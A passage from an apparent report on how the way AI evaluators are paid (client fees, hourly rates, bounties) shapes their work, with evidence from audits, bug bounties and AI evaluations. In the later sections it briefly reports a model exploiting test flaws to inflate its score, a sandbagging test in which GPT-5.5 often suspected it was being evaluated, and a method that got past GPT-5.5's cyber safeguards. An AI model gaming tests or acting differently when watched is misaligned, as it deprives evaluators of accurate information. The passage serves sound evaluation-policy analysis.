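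Areas with many testing facilities might differ from areas with few in ways the data do not capture, so the paper checked whether competition still raised pass rates where it should matter less. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not become more lenient when there were more facilities nearby, since they had no customers to lose. Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition did not raise their cars' pass rates either.

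The effect of competition also depended on the car's age. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but some of its monitors then show as not ready until someone has driven it for a while. The test allowed two such monitors in cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. Each extra competing garage raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones. These comparisons make a harmless explanation unlikely, although the garages were not part of a randomised experiment.

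Bribes probably played only a small part, since inspectors earned hourly wages and undercover investigations elsewhere had rarely found inspectors taking money. The leniency persisted despite regular government checks. In 2010 the state conducted nearly 7,000 overt and covert audits, at least one per facility, and revoked 66 licences.

The effect of one more rival is also only part of customers' influence, because a garage with no rivals nearby still wants repair work. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of older tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that testers fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed.

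### Factory audits paid for by the factory

Large brands have auditors check whether their suppliers use child labour, block fire exits or underpay workers. Either the brand or the supplier pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

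Auditors found 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid, a drop from an average of 6.5 violations to 5.9. The analysis compared audits of the same factory over time, so permanent differences between factories cannot explain the gap. It also adjusted for the size and training of the audit team, and for whether the auditors announced their visit.

However, the payer was not assigned at random, and payment was a control variable in the paper, which focused on the auditors themselves. Brands nearly always decided who would pay, and according to the paper's interviews they did not base the decision on a factory's record. Something else at a factory could still have changed at the same time as the payer. A randomised trial would be better evidence, and economists have run one with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

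The makeup of the audit team also influenced what auditors reported. Teams recorded 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. Each additional training course the best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more violations, so about four extra courses would offset the gap associated with supplier payment. An AI developer that wants a thorough evaluation should therefore ask who will be on the team as well as who will pay it.

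### What carries over to AI

The three studies point in the same direction, but their average effects are modest. Suppose payment by the developer reduced a careful AI evaluator's detection rate by 8%, from 60% to about 55%. In the earlier worked example, the chance of a flaw after a clean report would rise from 9.1% to 10.1%, whereas careless work would raise it to 18.4%. If the effect in AI were that small, evaluators who do too little work would be a greater risk to buyers than evaluators who favour their clients.

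There are reasons to expect a larger effect among AI evaluators. They have few potential clients, so they depend more on each one than a garage depends on a single car owner. They also have much more discretion than a mechanic running a computerised test, and in New York competition increased leniency only where the test was easy to manipulate. Bond issuers got the largest favours when the most money was at stake, which is worrying for evaluations that can delay the launch of a major model.

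New evaluators may be especially vulnerable to pressure to go easy on their clients. In New York, garages in their first year responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established garages did, and 40% of new entrants closed within that year. A start-up that needs its first contract with an AI developer is in a similar position. More evaluators would give the public more chances to find flaws, but developers would also have more evaluators to choose from. Even a little choice may be enough to make evaluators more lenient, since a garage's first nearby rival had about three times the effect that the paper's simpler estimate attributed to each rival.

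AI developers have more reason to want an accurate evaluation than car owners or factory managers do. The owner of an old car wants it to pass and has little use for an accurate reading, and a factory manager already knows whether the fire exits are locked. An AI developer often does not know what its own model can do. Like a supplier being audited, it wants a good report, but like the brand that buys from the supplier, it also needs to learn the truth before something goes wrong.

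Measuring which of these considerations matters most would be hard. Researchers found only about 166 external evaluations in the 75 system cards they mapped, and evaluators rarely publish their fees. With so few cases, a study could easily miss an effect as small as the one in the factory audits.

### The FrontierMath case

The best-known funding dispute in AI evaluation concerned FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, commissioned the problems from mathematicians and announced the set in November 2024. To keep it secret, Epoch had asked the mathematicians to sign confidentiality agreements and not to discuss the problems by email. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems, far more than earlier models. The same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support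 in a new version of the FrontierMath paper.

*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about this support. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu replied that the organisation had made a mistake. He wrote that its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's funding and access until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder.

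Epoch AI disclosed the full terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the questions and solutions for all except a 50-problem holdout set. Epoch was still completing that set, and OpenAI would receive only its questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also said the contract had not stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work, so Epoch was partly responsible for not telling them.

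OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems, as The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* also reported. One contributor doubted that a written promise would be much better, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept it. Other commenters noted that a company that can run a test whenever it likes can benefit without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the changes that raise the score. OpenAI's competitors could not do this with FrontierMath.

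These accounts contain no evidence that Epoch changed a result to please OpenAI, or that OpenAI broke its promise. Epoch's lead mathematician said he personally believed the o3 score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, but the case is relevant to safety evaluations because OpenAI's money came with ownership of the test, advance access to most of the answers and a say over when the public learned of the arrangement. Readers who believed that no AI company had seen the problems could not adjust their trust in the score accordingly.

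Epoch promised to disclose sponsorship and access from the start in future projects. Had it done so earlier, mathematicians could have declined the work and readers could have discounted the result. The holdout set goes further by letting Epoch check a developer's score against solutions the developer has never seen.

### Access as a form of payment

Some evaluators try to avoid the client-pays problem by refusing developers' fees, and a foundation can replace that income. But they still depend on developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic for access to unreleased models, training records and staff, which donors can't provide.

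A security breach gives some idea of how much METR's free tokens can be worth. METR (2026) disclosed that an intruder stole credentials from one of its systems and, in three weeks, used about $600,000 worth of credits that a developer had given METR for free. METR did not notice at first, partly because its own evaluations routinely use very large numbers of tokens.

The intruder, not METR, used the $600,000 in credits, and that figure is their value to a user, which may be well above what they cost the developer. Still, it exceeds the $400,000 penalty in the example above, so losing support on this scale could hurt an evaluator as much as losing a paying client.

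Access may matter more than the credits. An evaluator that can no longer study unreleased models loses much of what makes its work useful to donors, governments and the researchers it wants to hire. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it wanted formal commitments of access from developers but had none. The embedded arrangements of 2026 provide such commitments for particular projects, but several are short. When Apollo Research's four-month pilot at OpenAI ends, for example, Apollo will need OpenAI's agreement to continue, much as a paid contractor would.

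Refusing cash still helps, because it removes one source of pressure and lets an evaluator keep operating if it loses a developer's goodwill. An evaluator with its own money can also keep testing released models as an ordinary customer. But an evaluator's independence depends on who can end its access, and on what grounds, as well as on who pays its salaries.

### Can client payment still work?

A developer has good reasons to want accurate results, since a dangerous flaw discovered after release may lead to lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers. If it hires lenient evaluators and believes their reports, it misleads itself about how safe its system is.

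This argument is strongest for private reports that help a developer decide whether to release a model, and weaker for public reports, which may serve mainly to reassure outsiders. A developer would also suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may rationally accept a risk that the public would not.

Evaluators also have a reputation to protect, which discourages them from going easy on a company, and in AI this may work better than the earlier calculation suggests. Specialists read the reports closely, and several organisations often test the same model, so one evaluator's findings can show that another missed something. An evaluator funded by donations depends on people trusting its findings. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report, for instance, probably improved its standing with donors more than a polite endorsement would have.

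The public and donors may value an evaluator for being strict, but some clients value it for being easy to work with, so concern for its reputation may not make it stricter. S&P had a reputation to protect in 1974, and its ratings still rose when issuers began to pay. Reputation should therefore discourage leniency most when people outside the industry provide much of an evaluator's income and can see enough of its methods to judge how strict it is.

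Financial auditing is the most important example in favour of client payment. Listed companies around the world pay their own auditors, and investors rely on the audited accounts. The best-known failure is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company, and Koivula and Tlaie argue that it ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. The scandal ruined Andersen's reputation and destroyed the firm, but the prospect of such damage had not been enough to prevent the failure.

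American law no longer relies on reputation to keep auditors honest. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors hires a listed company's auditor, even though the company pays. The act bars the auditor from selling the client many kinds of consulting, and a public board inspects audit firms' work. Auditors also follow detailed standards, can be sued by investors, and usually have many clients.

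In financial auditing, client payment works alongside all of these safeguards, but AI evaluation has few of them so far. For instance, Accenture has a separate commercial partnership with Anthropic, and the rules for financial auditors restrict relationships of that kind.

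## What happens when evaluators are paid for their time?

Evaluators who charge for their work usually charge for effort, through a fixed fee, an hourly rate or reimbursement of their costs, and the amount doesn't depend on what they find. All of these arrangements can fund careful work, but none makes careful work the most profitable option.

Suppose all costs in the worked example are staff time at $200 an hour. Careless work takes 500 hours and careful work takes 1,000, which accounts for the extra $100,000. An evaluator could also pad the job by recording 1,000 hours but spending half of them on prompts that have already failed, and would then find no more flaws than with careless work.

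| How the evaluator works | Chance of detecting a flaw | Profit on a fixed fee of $250,000 | Profit at $250 an hour | Profit if the client covers costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, 500 hours | 10% | $150,000 | $25,000 | $0 |
| Careful, 1,000 hours | 60% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Padded, 1,000 hours | 10% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

Raising a fixed fee doesn't make careful work more attractive, because the evaluator gets the increase whether or not the work is careful. An hourly rate removes the reason to stop early, but the evaluator earns as much for padded hours as for hours spent really searching.

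Careful work becomes less profitable if the evaluator wants the client's next contract, because it produces more adverse reports, which make renewal less likely. With the renewal chances assumed earlier, this costs the evaluator an average of $40,000 in future profit. At the hourly rate, careful work would then earn only $10,000, compared with $25,000 for careless work and $50,000 for padding.

An evaluator whose costs are covered has no financial stake in the work, so the quality depends on how much its staff care about the answer. It also has no reason to keep those costs down.

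Developers also buy time from individual experts. When OpenAI invited specialists to join its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it promised to pay them for time spent on projects but published no rates. Members might contribute as little as five hours a year, under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI chose whom to call on for each project. An expert with so few hours can try ideas from their own field but has little time to build tools or investigate a strange result.

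Some of this work would be hard to pay for any other way. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The experts then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. They were producing judgements, and a judgement that the model helps little can be as useful as one that it helps a lot.

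### Why a bonus can make an evaluation worse

A buyer might try to improve on a fixed fee by adding a bonus for something it can count, such as the number of standard tests completed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why this can backfire. They wanted to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even when some of the work is easy to measure well. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

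In the model, an agent divides its effort between two tasks, only one of which the principal can measure. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured output. In the simplest version, both tasks are equally tiring per hour, and the agent is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus.

Without a bonus, the agent doesn't mind how it divides its hours between the measured task and the unmeasured one, and will follow the principal's instructions. Any positive bonus makes an hour on the measured task worth more to the agent, so it moves all its effort there. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is therefore zero. This holds even when the agent doesn't mind financial risk, although aversion to that risk is the usual explanation for fixed wages.

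Suppose an evaluation team will work conscientiously for ten weeks on a fixed fee. The buyer wants four weeks spent on a standard test suite and six on a search for failures nobody has thought of yet. If the buyer adds $5,000 for each week's worth of completed tests, the team can earn an extra $30,000 by giving up the search. The buyer would then pay $50,000 in bonuses for ten weeks of standard tests and no search. The team might work an eleventh week for a larger bonus, but it would spend that week on the suite too.

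Real tasks don't always compete so directly. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived the best bonus for the general case. Leaving out an adjustment for risk, it is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more effort on the measured task and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured task. The fraction comes from the agent's costs, and it equals the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra hour of measured effort displaces.

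Suppose an extra hour on the test suite is worth $300 to the buyer and an extra hour of searching is worth $500. If each hour on the suite displaces half an hour of searching, the best bonus for time on the suite is $50 an hour. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives minus $200, so the buyer should offer no bonus. If running the suite makes searching easier, for instance because odd transcripts suggest where to look, the fraction of an hour displaced is negative and the bonus should be more than $300.

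The argument for a fixed fee assumes that the evaluator will do some good work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend this assumption on the grounds that people may enjoy working up to a point. That seems plausible for safety researchers, many of whom chose the field because they worry about the risks. It is less plausible for expenses such as computing, which people don't enjoy paying. A buyer that relies on evaluators' own motivation to put in the hours should therefore pay for computing separately.

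In the same model, Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A buyer could hire one firm to run the standard suite at a price per completed test and pay a different team a fixed fee to search for unknown failures. The second team would miss the hints that come from running the suite, unless the first firm shared its transcripts.

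### The same model on different budgets

Cutting corners matters in AI evaluation because extra effort can change the result a great deal. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has shown this by varying how many tokens a model may use on each task. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which here means the length of cybersecurity task, in skilled human time, that the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million.

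One of AISI's tests simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget under 30 million tokens. An evaluator using a smaller budget would have accurately reported that the model failed to complete the attack, but the report would have misled readers about what the model could do.

The extra computing is not always expensive. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about 8% of AISI's tasks for the first time. At the higher limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 at $10 a run. An evaluator on a fixed fee still saves money by setting a lower limit, and the bill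 grows with more tasks, more repeats and more expensive models.

Other subjects respond differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than published evaluations typically use and averaged the gains.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
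| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and got credit if any was correct, and in half of the attempts it learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Such generous scoring is fair for testing hacking, since an intruder can see whether a break-in worked, but it exaggerates how useful a model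 would be to someone who cannot check its answers.

More spending sometimes improves results very little. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget gave one model a negligible improvement on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending. But on BOTS v1, another security benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score with roughly a tenth of the tokens that the DeepSeek runs used.

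The age of the model may explain some of the disagreement. AISI and Irregular found that, until late 2025, many models' performance levelled off early and extra budget mostly added cost. Newer models benefit more from extra budget. A contract that keeps the same token limit may therefore buy a weaker evaluation each year, even if the evaluator works just as hard.

Elicitation also takes skilled labour. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found a way around them that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to build custom software that applied the method throughout long interactions. An evaluator typing prompts by hand might have missed how widely it worked.

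### How the money shapes the work

A fixed fee for a defined list of tests naturally leads to checklist work. The evaluator can prove that it ran every test, and neither side has to argue about whether an open-ended search was thorough enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own methods and criteria and to adjust the scope as problems emerge. But under a fixed fee, an evaluator that widens the scope pays for the extra work itself.

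Weak elicitation is harder to notice. An evaluator can run every agreed test with a low token limit and one attempt per task, and the report will look the same as one from a more thorough evaluation unless it gives those settings.

If the client pays for tokens, an evaluator can pad its token use as well as its hours. Irregular's measure of cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, helps show when spending stops being useful. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A buyer that sees only the token bill can't tell whether the budget was too small, about right or too large.

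A budget also limits how much an honest evaluator can test. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on simulated network attacks with a limit of 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI disclosed this and said it expected further gains with more tokens. For its standard time-horizon estimates, AISI used a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens to make models easier to compare, and it called this limit relatively low. Those estimates also relied on just six tasks of eight hours or longer.

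A commercial evaluator can face the same problem when its contract caps billable hours. If the cap is 600 hours and careful work takes 1,000, the evaluator must either work the other 400 hours unpaid, at a cost of $80,000, or leave out part of the evaluation. The sensible choice is to leave part out and tell readers, but admitting the omission may make the evaluator look worse than a rival that says nothing.

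### Standards for effort

Buyers and regulators can set standards for the work that goes into an evaluation even if they cannot judge its result. The simplest is disclosure, and OpenAI's playbook recommends that reports state the number of turns, tokens and attempts, the running time, the cost and, where it applies, the expected cost per success. These figures can change how readers interpret a result. If each attempt costs $10 and 5% succeed, an attacker can expect one success for every $200 spent, which is less reassuring than the 5% success rate alone.

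OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure" and says that a score still rising at the budget limit should count only as a lower bound. These are good rules, and to OpenAI's credit, they would make its own models look more dangerous. But OpenAI's list omits staff hours, which matter when the evaluation depends on people trying new ideas.

Disclosing hours and access dates would fill part of that gap. Readers should know whether a team had access to a model for three days or two months, and AEF-1 already covers access. But hours are easy to inflate, and disclosing them rewards evaluators for recording more.

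Published logs are harder to fake because they show what the evaluator tried. Another specialist can see whether the evaluator abandoned a promising attack or ran the same prompt 200 times. But logs of dangerous capability tests may teach readers how to do harm, and OpenAI's sample contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the logs privately, although somebody would have to pay for that time too.

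A minimum elicitation budget addresses the problem more directly. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model keeps solving new tasks as it gets more compute. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the most out of its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex. This advice is useful because the developer knows its model best, but an evaluator that followed only this advice would test only what the developer had thought of.

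Meeting any minimum is itself a measurable task, so Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning applies to it. If buyers reward evaluators for using more tokens, evaluators will use more tokens and spend less time thinking about where to look. It is better to require a minimum and reimburse it at cost, so that evaluators gain nothing by skimping or overspending.

Evaluators should also report scores at several budgets. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the search ended too soon, regardless of how many hours were billed. If scores level off, McFadyen and colleagues point out that the model may have reached its limit, or that time limits and poor handling of long tasks may have prevented it from using the extra budget.

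### What payment for effort does well

Evaluators who are paid for their time earn money even when they find nothing. In the worked example, 88 out of every 100 careful evaluations end in a clean report, and the evaluator needs an income from those too. Paying for time also funds slow research that may never uncover a flaw in any particular model, such as timing human experts on long tasks or building new tests.

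Paying evaluators for their time can support research into questions that nobody in the industry especially wants answered. AISI's work on token budgets suggested that its earlier estimates had been too low. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. An evaluator whose income came from delivering standard tests would have had little reason to investigate whether those tests were adequate.

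Evaluators whose pay does not depend on their findings also have less reason to exaggerate. METR's first estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and disallowing those successes reduced the estimate to about six hours. A bonus for alarming results would have discouraged this review, which made the model look less capable.

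Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 had a less clear result. Apollo told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release, and checked whether it would deliberately do badly. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with none of the comparison samples. An evaluator paid for its time can report this result as it is, even though it neither shows a flaw nor clears the model.

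Hourly pay leaves evaluators with one reason to exaggerate. A worrying preliminary result can justify another month of work, so an evaluator may say a doubtful finding needs more investigation. The buyer can limit this by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify an extension, or by asking someone who won't do the extra work whether it is necessary.

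## What happens when evaluators are paid for what they find?

A buyer that pays evaluators only for the flaws they find does not need to know how hard they worked. Evaluators who work less carefully find less and earn less, and those who overstate their hours gain nothing. But the buyer must offer enough to make careful work worthwhile, and the reward has to be very large when flaws are rare.

### How large the bounty must be

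In the worked example, careful work costs the evaluator an extra $100,000 and raises the chance of finding a flaw from 2% to 12%. That gain is the 20% chance that a flaw exists multiplied by the 50-point improvement in detection, so a bounty of B dollars makes careful work worthwhile only if

0.2 × 0.5 × B ≥ $100,000

so B must be at least $1 million. If the chance of a flaw is only 2%, careful work raises the chance of finding one by a single percentage point, and the bounty must be at least $10 million. The safer the system, the larger the prize needed to keep evaluators looking carefully.

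The larger prize doesn't raise the buyer's average bill. Careful evaluators would collect $1 million in 12% of evaluations if 20% of models are flawed, or $10 million in 1.2% of evaluations if 2% are, so the buyer pays an average of $120,000 per evaluation either way. But each flaw found costs the buyer ten times as much with the larger prize, and the evaluator's income becomes much less predictable. The chance of having earned nothing after ten careful evaluations rises from 28% to 89%. Few small organisations could afford that risk, so they would want extra pay for taking it.

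The $1 million bounty also doesn't cover the cost of the work. In the example, a careful evaluation takes $200,000 of staff time, but the bounty pays only $120,000 on average. To close the gap, the buyer could raise the bounty to about $1.7 million or add a fixed fee of $80,000. The fixed fee doesn't change the incentive to be careful, and it exposes the evaluator to less risk than a larger bounty would.

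An evaluator that hopes for repeat business needs an even bigger bounty. If an adverse report costs it $400,000 in expected future profit, as assumed earlier, the minimum bounty rises by that amount, to $1.4 million.

These calculations assume the buyer and the evaluator agree on how likely a flaw is. If the buyer offers $1 million because it puts the chance at 20%, but the evaluator puts it at 2%, the evaluator expects $100,000 of extra work to earn it only $10,000. Each clean report on a developer's models gives evaluators more reason to think the next model is sound, so a bounty that attracted careful work last year may be too small this year.

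### Google's higher rewards

Bounties for software vulnerabilities are much older than bounties for unsafe model behaviour, so the best evidence on the effects of larger rewards comes from software security. The rewards in Google's main bounty programme had barely changed since 2013 when Google raised them in July 2024. The maximum for a single flaw went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for flaws in its least important products stayed about the same.

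Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, studied vulnerabilities reported to Google between January 2023 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 957 vulnerabilities from 487 researchers. They compared these with 367 vulnerabilities from two other Google programmes whose reward tables had not changed. They stopped at the end of 2024 partly because AI tools became popular among bug hunters the following year.

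After the increase, Google received about 48 vulnerabilities a month, up from 35. The monthly count at the comparison programmes went from about 15 to 16.5. Valuable findings grew fastest. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as having exceptional merit rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Flaws in the top tier, where an attack could have global impact, went from about 1% of the total to about 7%. The comparison programmes had no statistically significant change in any type of flaw.

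| Type of flaw | Extra flaws per month | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 5.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| High merit | 3.2 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Top tier | 3.0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The elasticity is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. Across all flaws, the number rose by 37% and the average reward by 177%, which gives an elasticity of about 0.2. An elasticity above 1 means findings grew faster than rewards. The intervals for the most valuable flaws are wide because there were few of them. Three more top-tier flaws a month is only 18 over the six months after the increase.

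Google probably spent most of the extra money on flaws that researchers would have reported anyway. Multiplying the number of flaws by the average reward suggests that its monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to $202,000 after the change. Even if the higher rewards caused all of the increase in reported flaws, each additional flaw cost Google about $11,500, nearly three times the new average reward. That may still be good value for a company with so many users to protect.

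Established researchers found more high-value flaws than before. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that some bug hunters are professionals who go where the pay justifies the effort, and others come across a flaw while using a product and need only enough money to make writing a report worthwhile. A buyer looking for flaws that take months to find needs the professionals.

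The study's evidence on cause and effect is less certain. Wang and colleagues, all affiliated with Google, tested for a sudden jump when the new rewards began. They found a statistically significant jump in top-tier flaws but not in the total. When they excluded Google's cloud products, the total no longer rose, although high-value findings still did. They also warn that difficult flaws can take months to find, that the supply of flaws changes as Google updates its software, and that events at other companies could have influenced researchers.

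Google also redrew the categories in its reward table in July 2024, so reviewers may have put some flaws in the top tier that they would previously have put elsewhere. The elasticities also call for caution because the average reward paid depends on which flaws people report as well as on the prices Google offers. That average rose by 76% even in the comparison programmes, whose reward tables stayed the same.

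An earlier study by Sridhar and Ng (2021) used more than 3,800 monthly observations of programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. According to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), the study estimated a low median elasticity and concluded that researchers work mainly for reasons other than money. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Google's elasticity for all flaws was also low. Higher rewards had a strong effect only on the rarest and best findings, which a median across many ordinary programmes could easily hide. A buyer with a limited budget should therefore raise only its top rewards.

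### What else a bounty encourages

A bounty rewards any report that qualifies for payment, and evaluators can produce more of those without making anyone safer.

The flaws that are easiest to find and prove attract the most attention. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon fits in one message, and a reviewer can try it in minutes. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice to some groups of patients may do more harm, but showing the difference takes thousands of comparisons. GitGuardian, a security company, had a similar problem when it reported leaked private keys. Oyama and colleagues recount that reviewers acknowledged the reports but paid nothing because they wanted proof that someone could exploit the keys. GitGuardian could have obtained that proof only by carrying out an attack.

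Prices also affect which flaws researchers look for among those that are equally easy to prove. After Google raised its rewards, the share of flaws that were in its ordinary products fell from about 29% to 14%. Google presumably wanted researchers to move to more sensitive targets. If a buyer misjudges which flaws matter, its prices will draw researchers to the wrong targets just as effectively.

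Evaluators have reason to exaggerate severity when their reward depends on it. Under Google's new table, one kind of flaw in a top-tier product earns up to $50,000 if it exposes sensitive personal information, but only up to $13,337 if it exposes less important data. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the open-source program curl, has complained about bug reporters who go to extremes to present whatever they find as a critical vulnerability. An AI evaluator could do the same by claiming that a model helped with a biological weapon when it only produced a paragraph found in any textbook.

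Evaluators can also earn more by splitting one flaw into several reports. Suppose a model's safeguards fail whenever a user writes in a rare language, and a bounty pays $10,000 per flaw. An evaluator could submit separate reports about malware, weapons and fraud and ask for $30,000, even though one fix would solve all three. Google tries to trace reports to the underlying problem and treats those with the same cause as duplicates. Tracing is harder with an AI model because the developer may not know whether two failures have the same cause until it has tried to fix one of them.

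An evaluator who expects rewards to rise may hold a finding back. Suppose a researcher had found a flaw worth Google's maximum reward in June 2024 and knew that the increase was coming. The reward would have more than tripled within a month, so waiting would have been profitable unless the chance of a rival reporting the flaw first was above 69%. Users would have remained exposed during that month.

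Rewards can also fall after the evaluator has done the work. By May 2026 HackerOne had cut its payouts for critical flaws by more than 75%. Lyons (2026), in *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*, reports that at least one researcher received a drastically reduced reward for a flaw reported months earlier to its Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for open-source software. Such cuts give researchers a reason to try other buyers. Exploit brokers, who trade in ways of breaking into software, offer far more than bounty programmes for the few kinds of flaw they want.

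Rivals also duplicate one another's work, because a bounty usually pays only the first person to report a flaw. If two careful evaluators search the same model in the worked example and their chances are independent, at least one of them detects an existing flaw 84% of the time, compared with 60% for one evaluator alone. But each will sometimes find a flaw and go unpaid because the other reported it first. If they are equally likely to report first when both find the flaw, the bounty needed to keep both careful rises from $1 million to about $1.4 million. Oyama and colleagues cite research on a bounty platform during the COVID-19 pandemic, when more people took up bug hunting and valid duplicate reports increased disproportionately.

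Evaluators don't report clean results because nobody pays them to. If a bounty attracts no reports, the buyer can't tell whether a hundred experts searched for weeks or nobody took part. This is a bigger drawback for AI safety than for ordinary software, since a decision to release a model often depends on evidence that it lacks some dangerous ability. The buyer could pay a small fee for records of failed attempts, but it would then be paying for effort again, with the difficulties that involves.

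### Junk reports and the end of curl's bounty

The worked example assumed that evaluators never raise false alarms, which is unrealistic when reports can earn money and cost almost nothing to write. If a language model can produce a plausible report for $1, sending such reports to a programme that pays $10,000 for each accepted one is profitable as long as reviewers accept more than one in 10,000.

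Curl, a free program for transferring data, is installed perhaps thirty billion times in phones, cars and other devices. Its bug bounty, funded by the Internet Bug Bounty, began in April 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Many of the rest were AI-generated "slop", and the maintainers spent long hours showing that the problems did not exist. Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, which its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described as an attempt to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

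Sorting valid reports from invalid ones, known as triage, can easily cost more than the rewards. Suppose each report takes two hours to check, at $200 an hour. If 15% of reports are valid, the project spends about $2,700 on triage per valid report. If 5% are valid, it spends $8,000, roughly seven times the average reward that curl paid. Triage is also often done by the people who would otherwise be fixing the flaws.

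Stenberg suspected that money explained much of the flood of reports. But according to HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Node, had received about as many reports as before or slightly fewer, so money can't be the whole explanation.

Reports declined in the weeks after the bounty ended, although Stenberg noted in February that some AI junk was still arriving. In March curl returned to HackerOne, which it had left when it closed the bounty, but still offered no rewards. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that junk was no longer a problem by late April. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all were written with AI, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities.

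In etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes this improvement mainly to better AI tools and says that countless other projects had seen the same change. Ending the bounty may also have helped by discouraging the worst reporters, but in curl's case that effect can't be separated from the effect of better tools.

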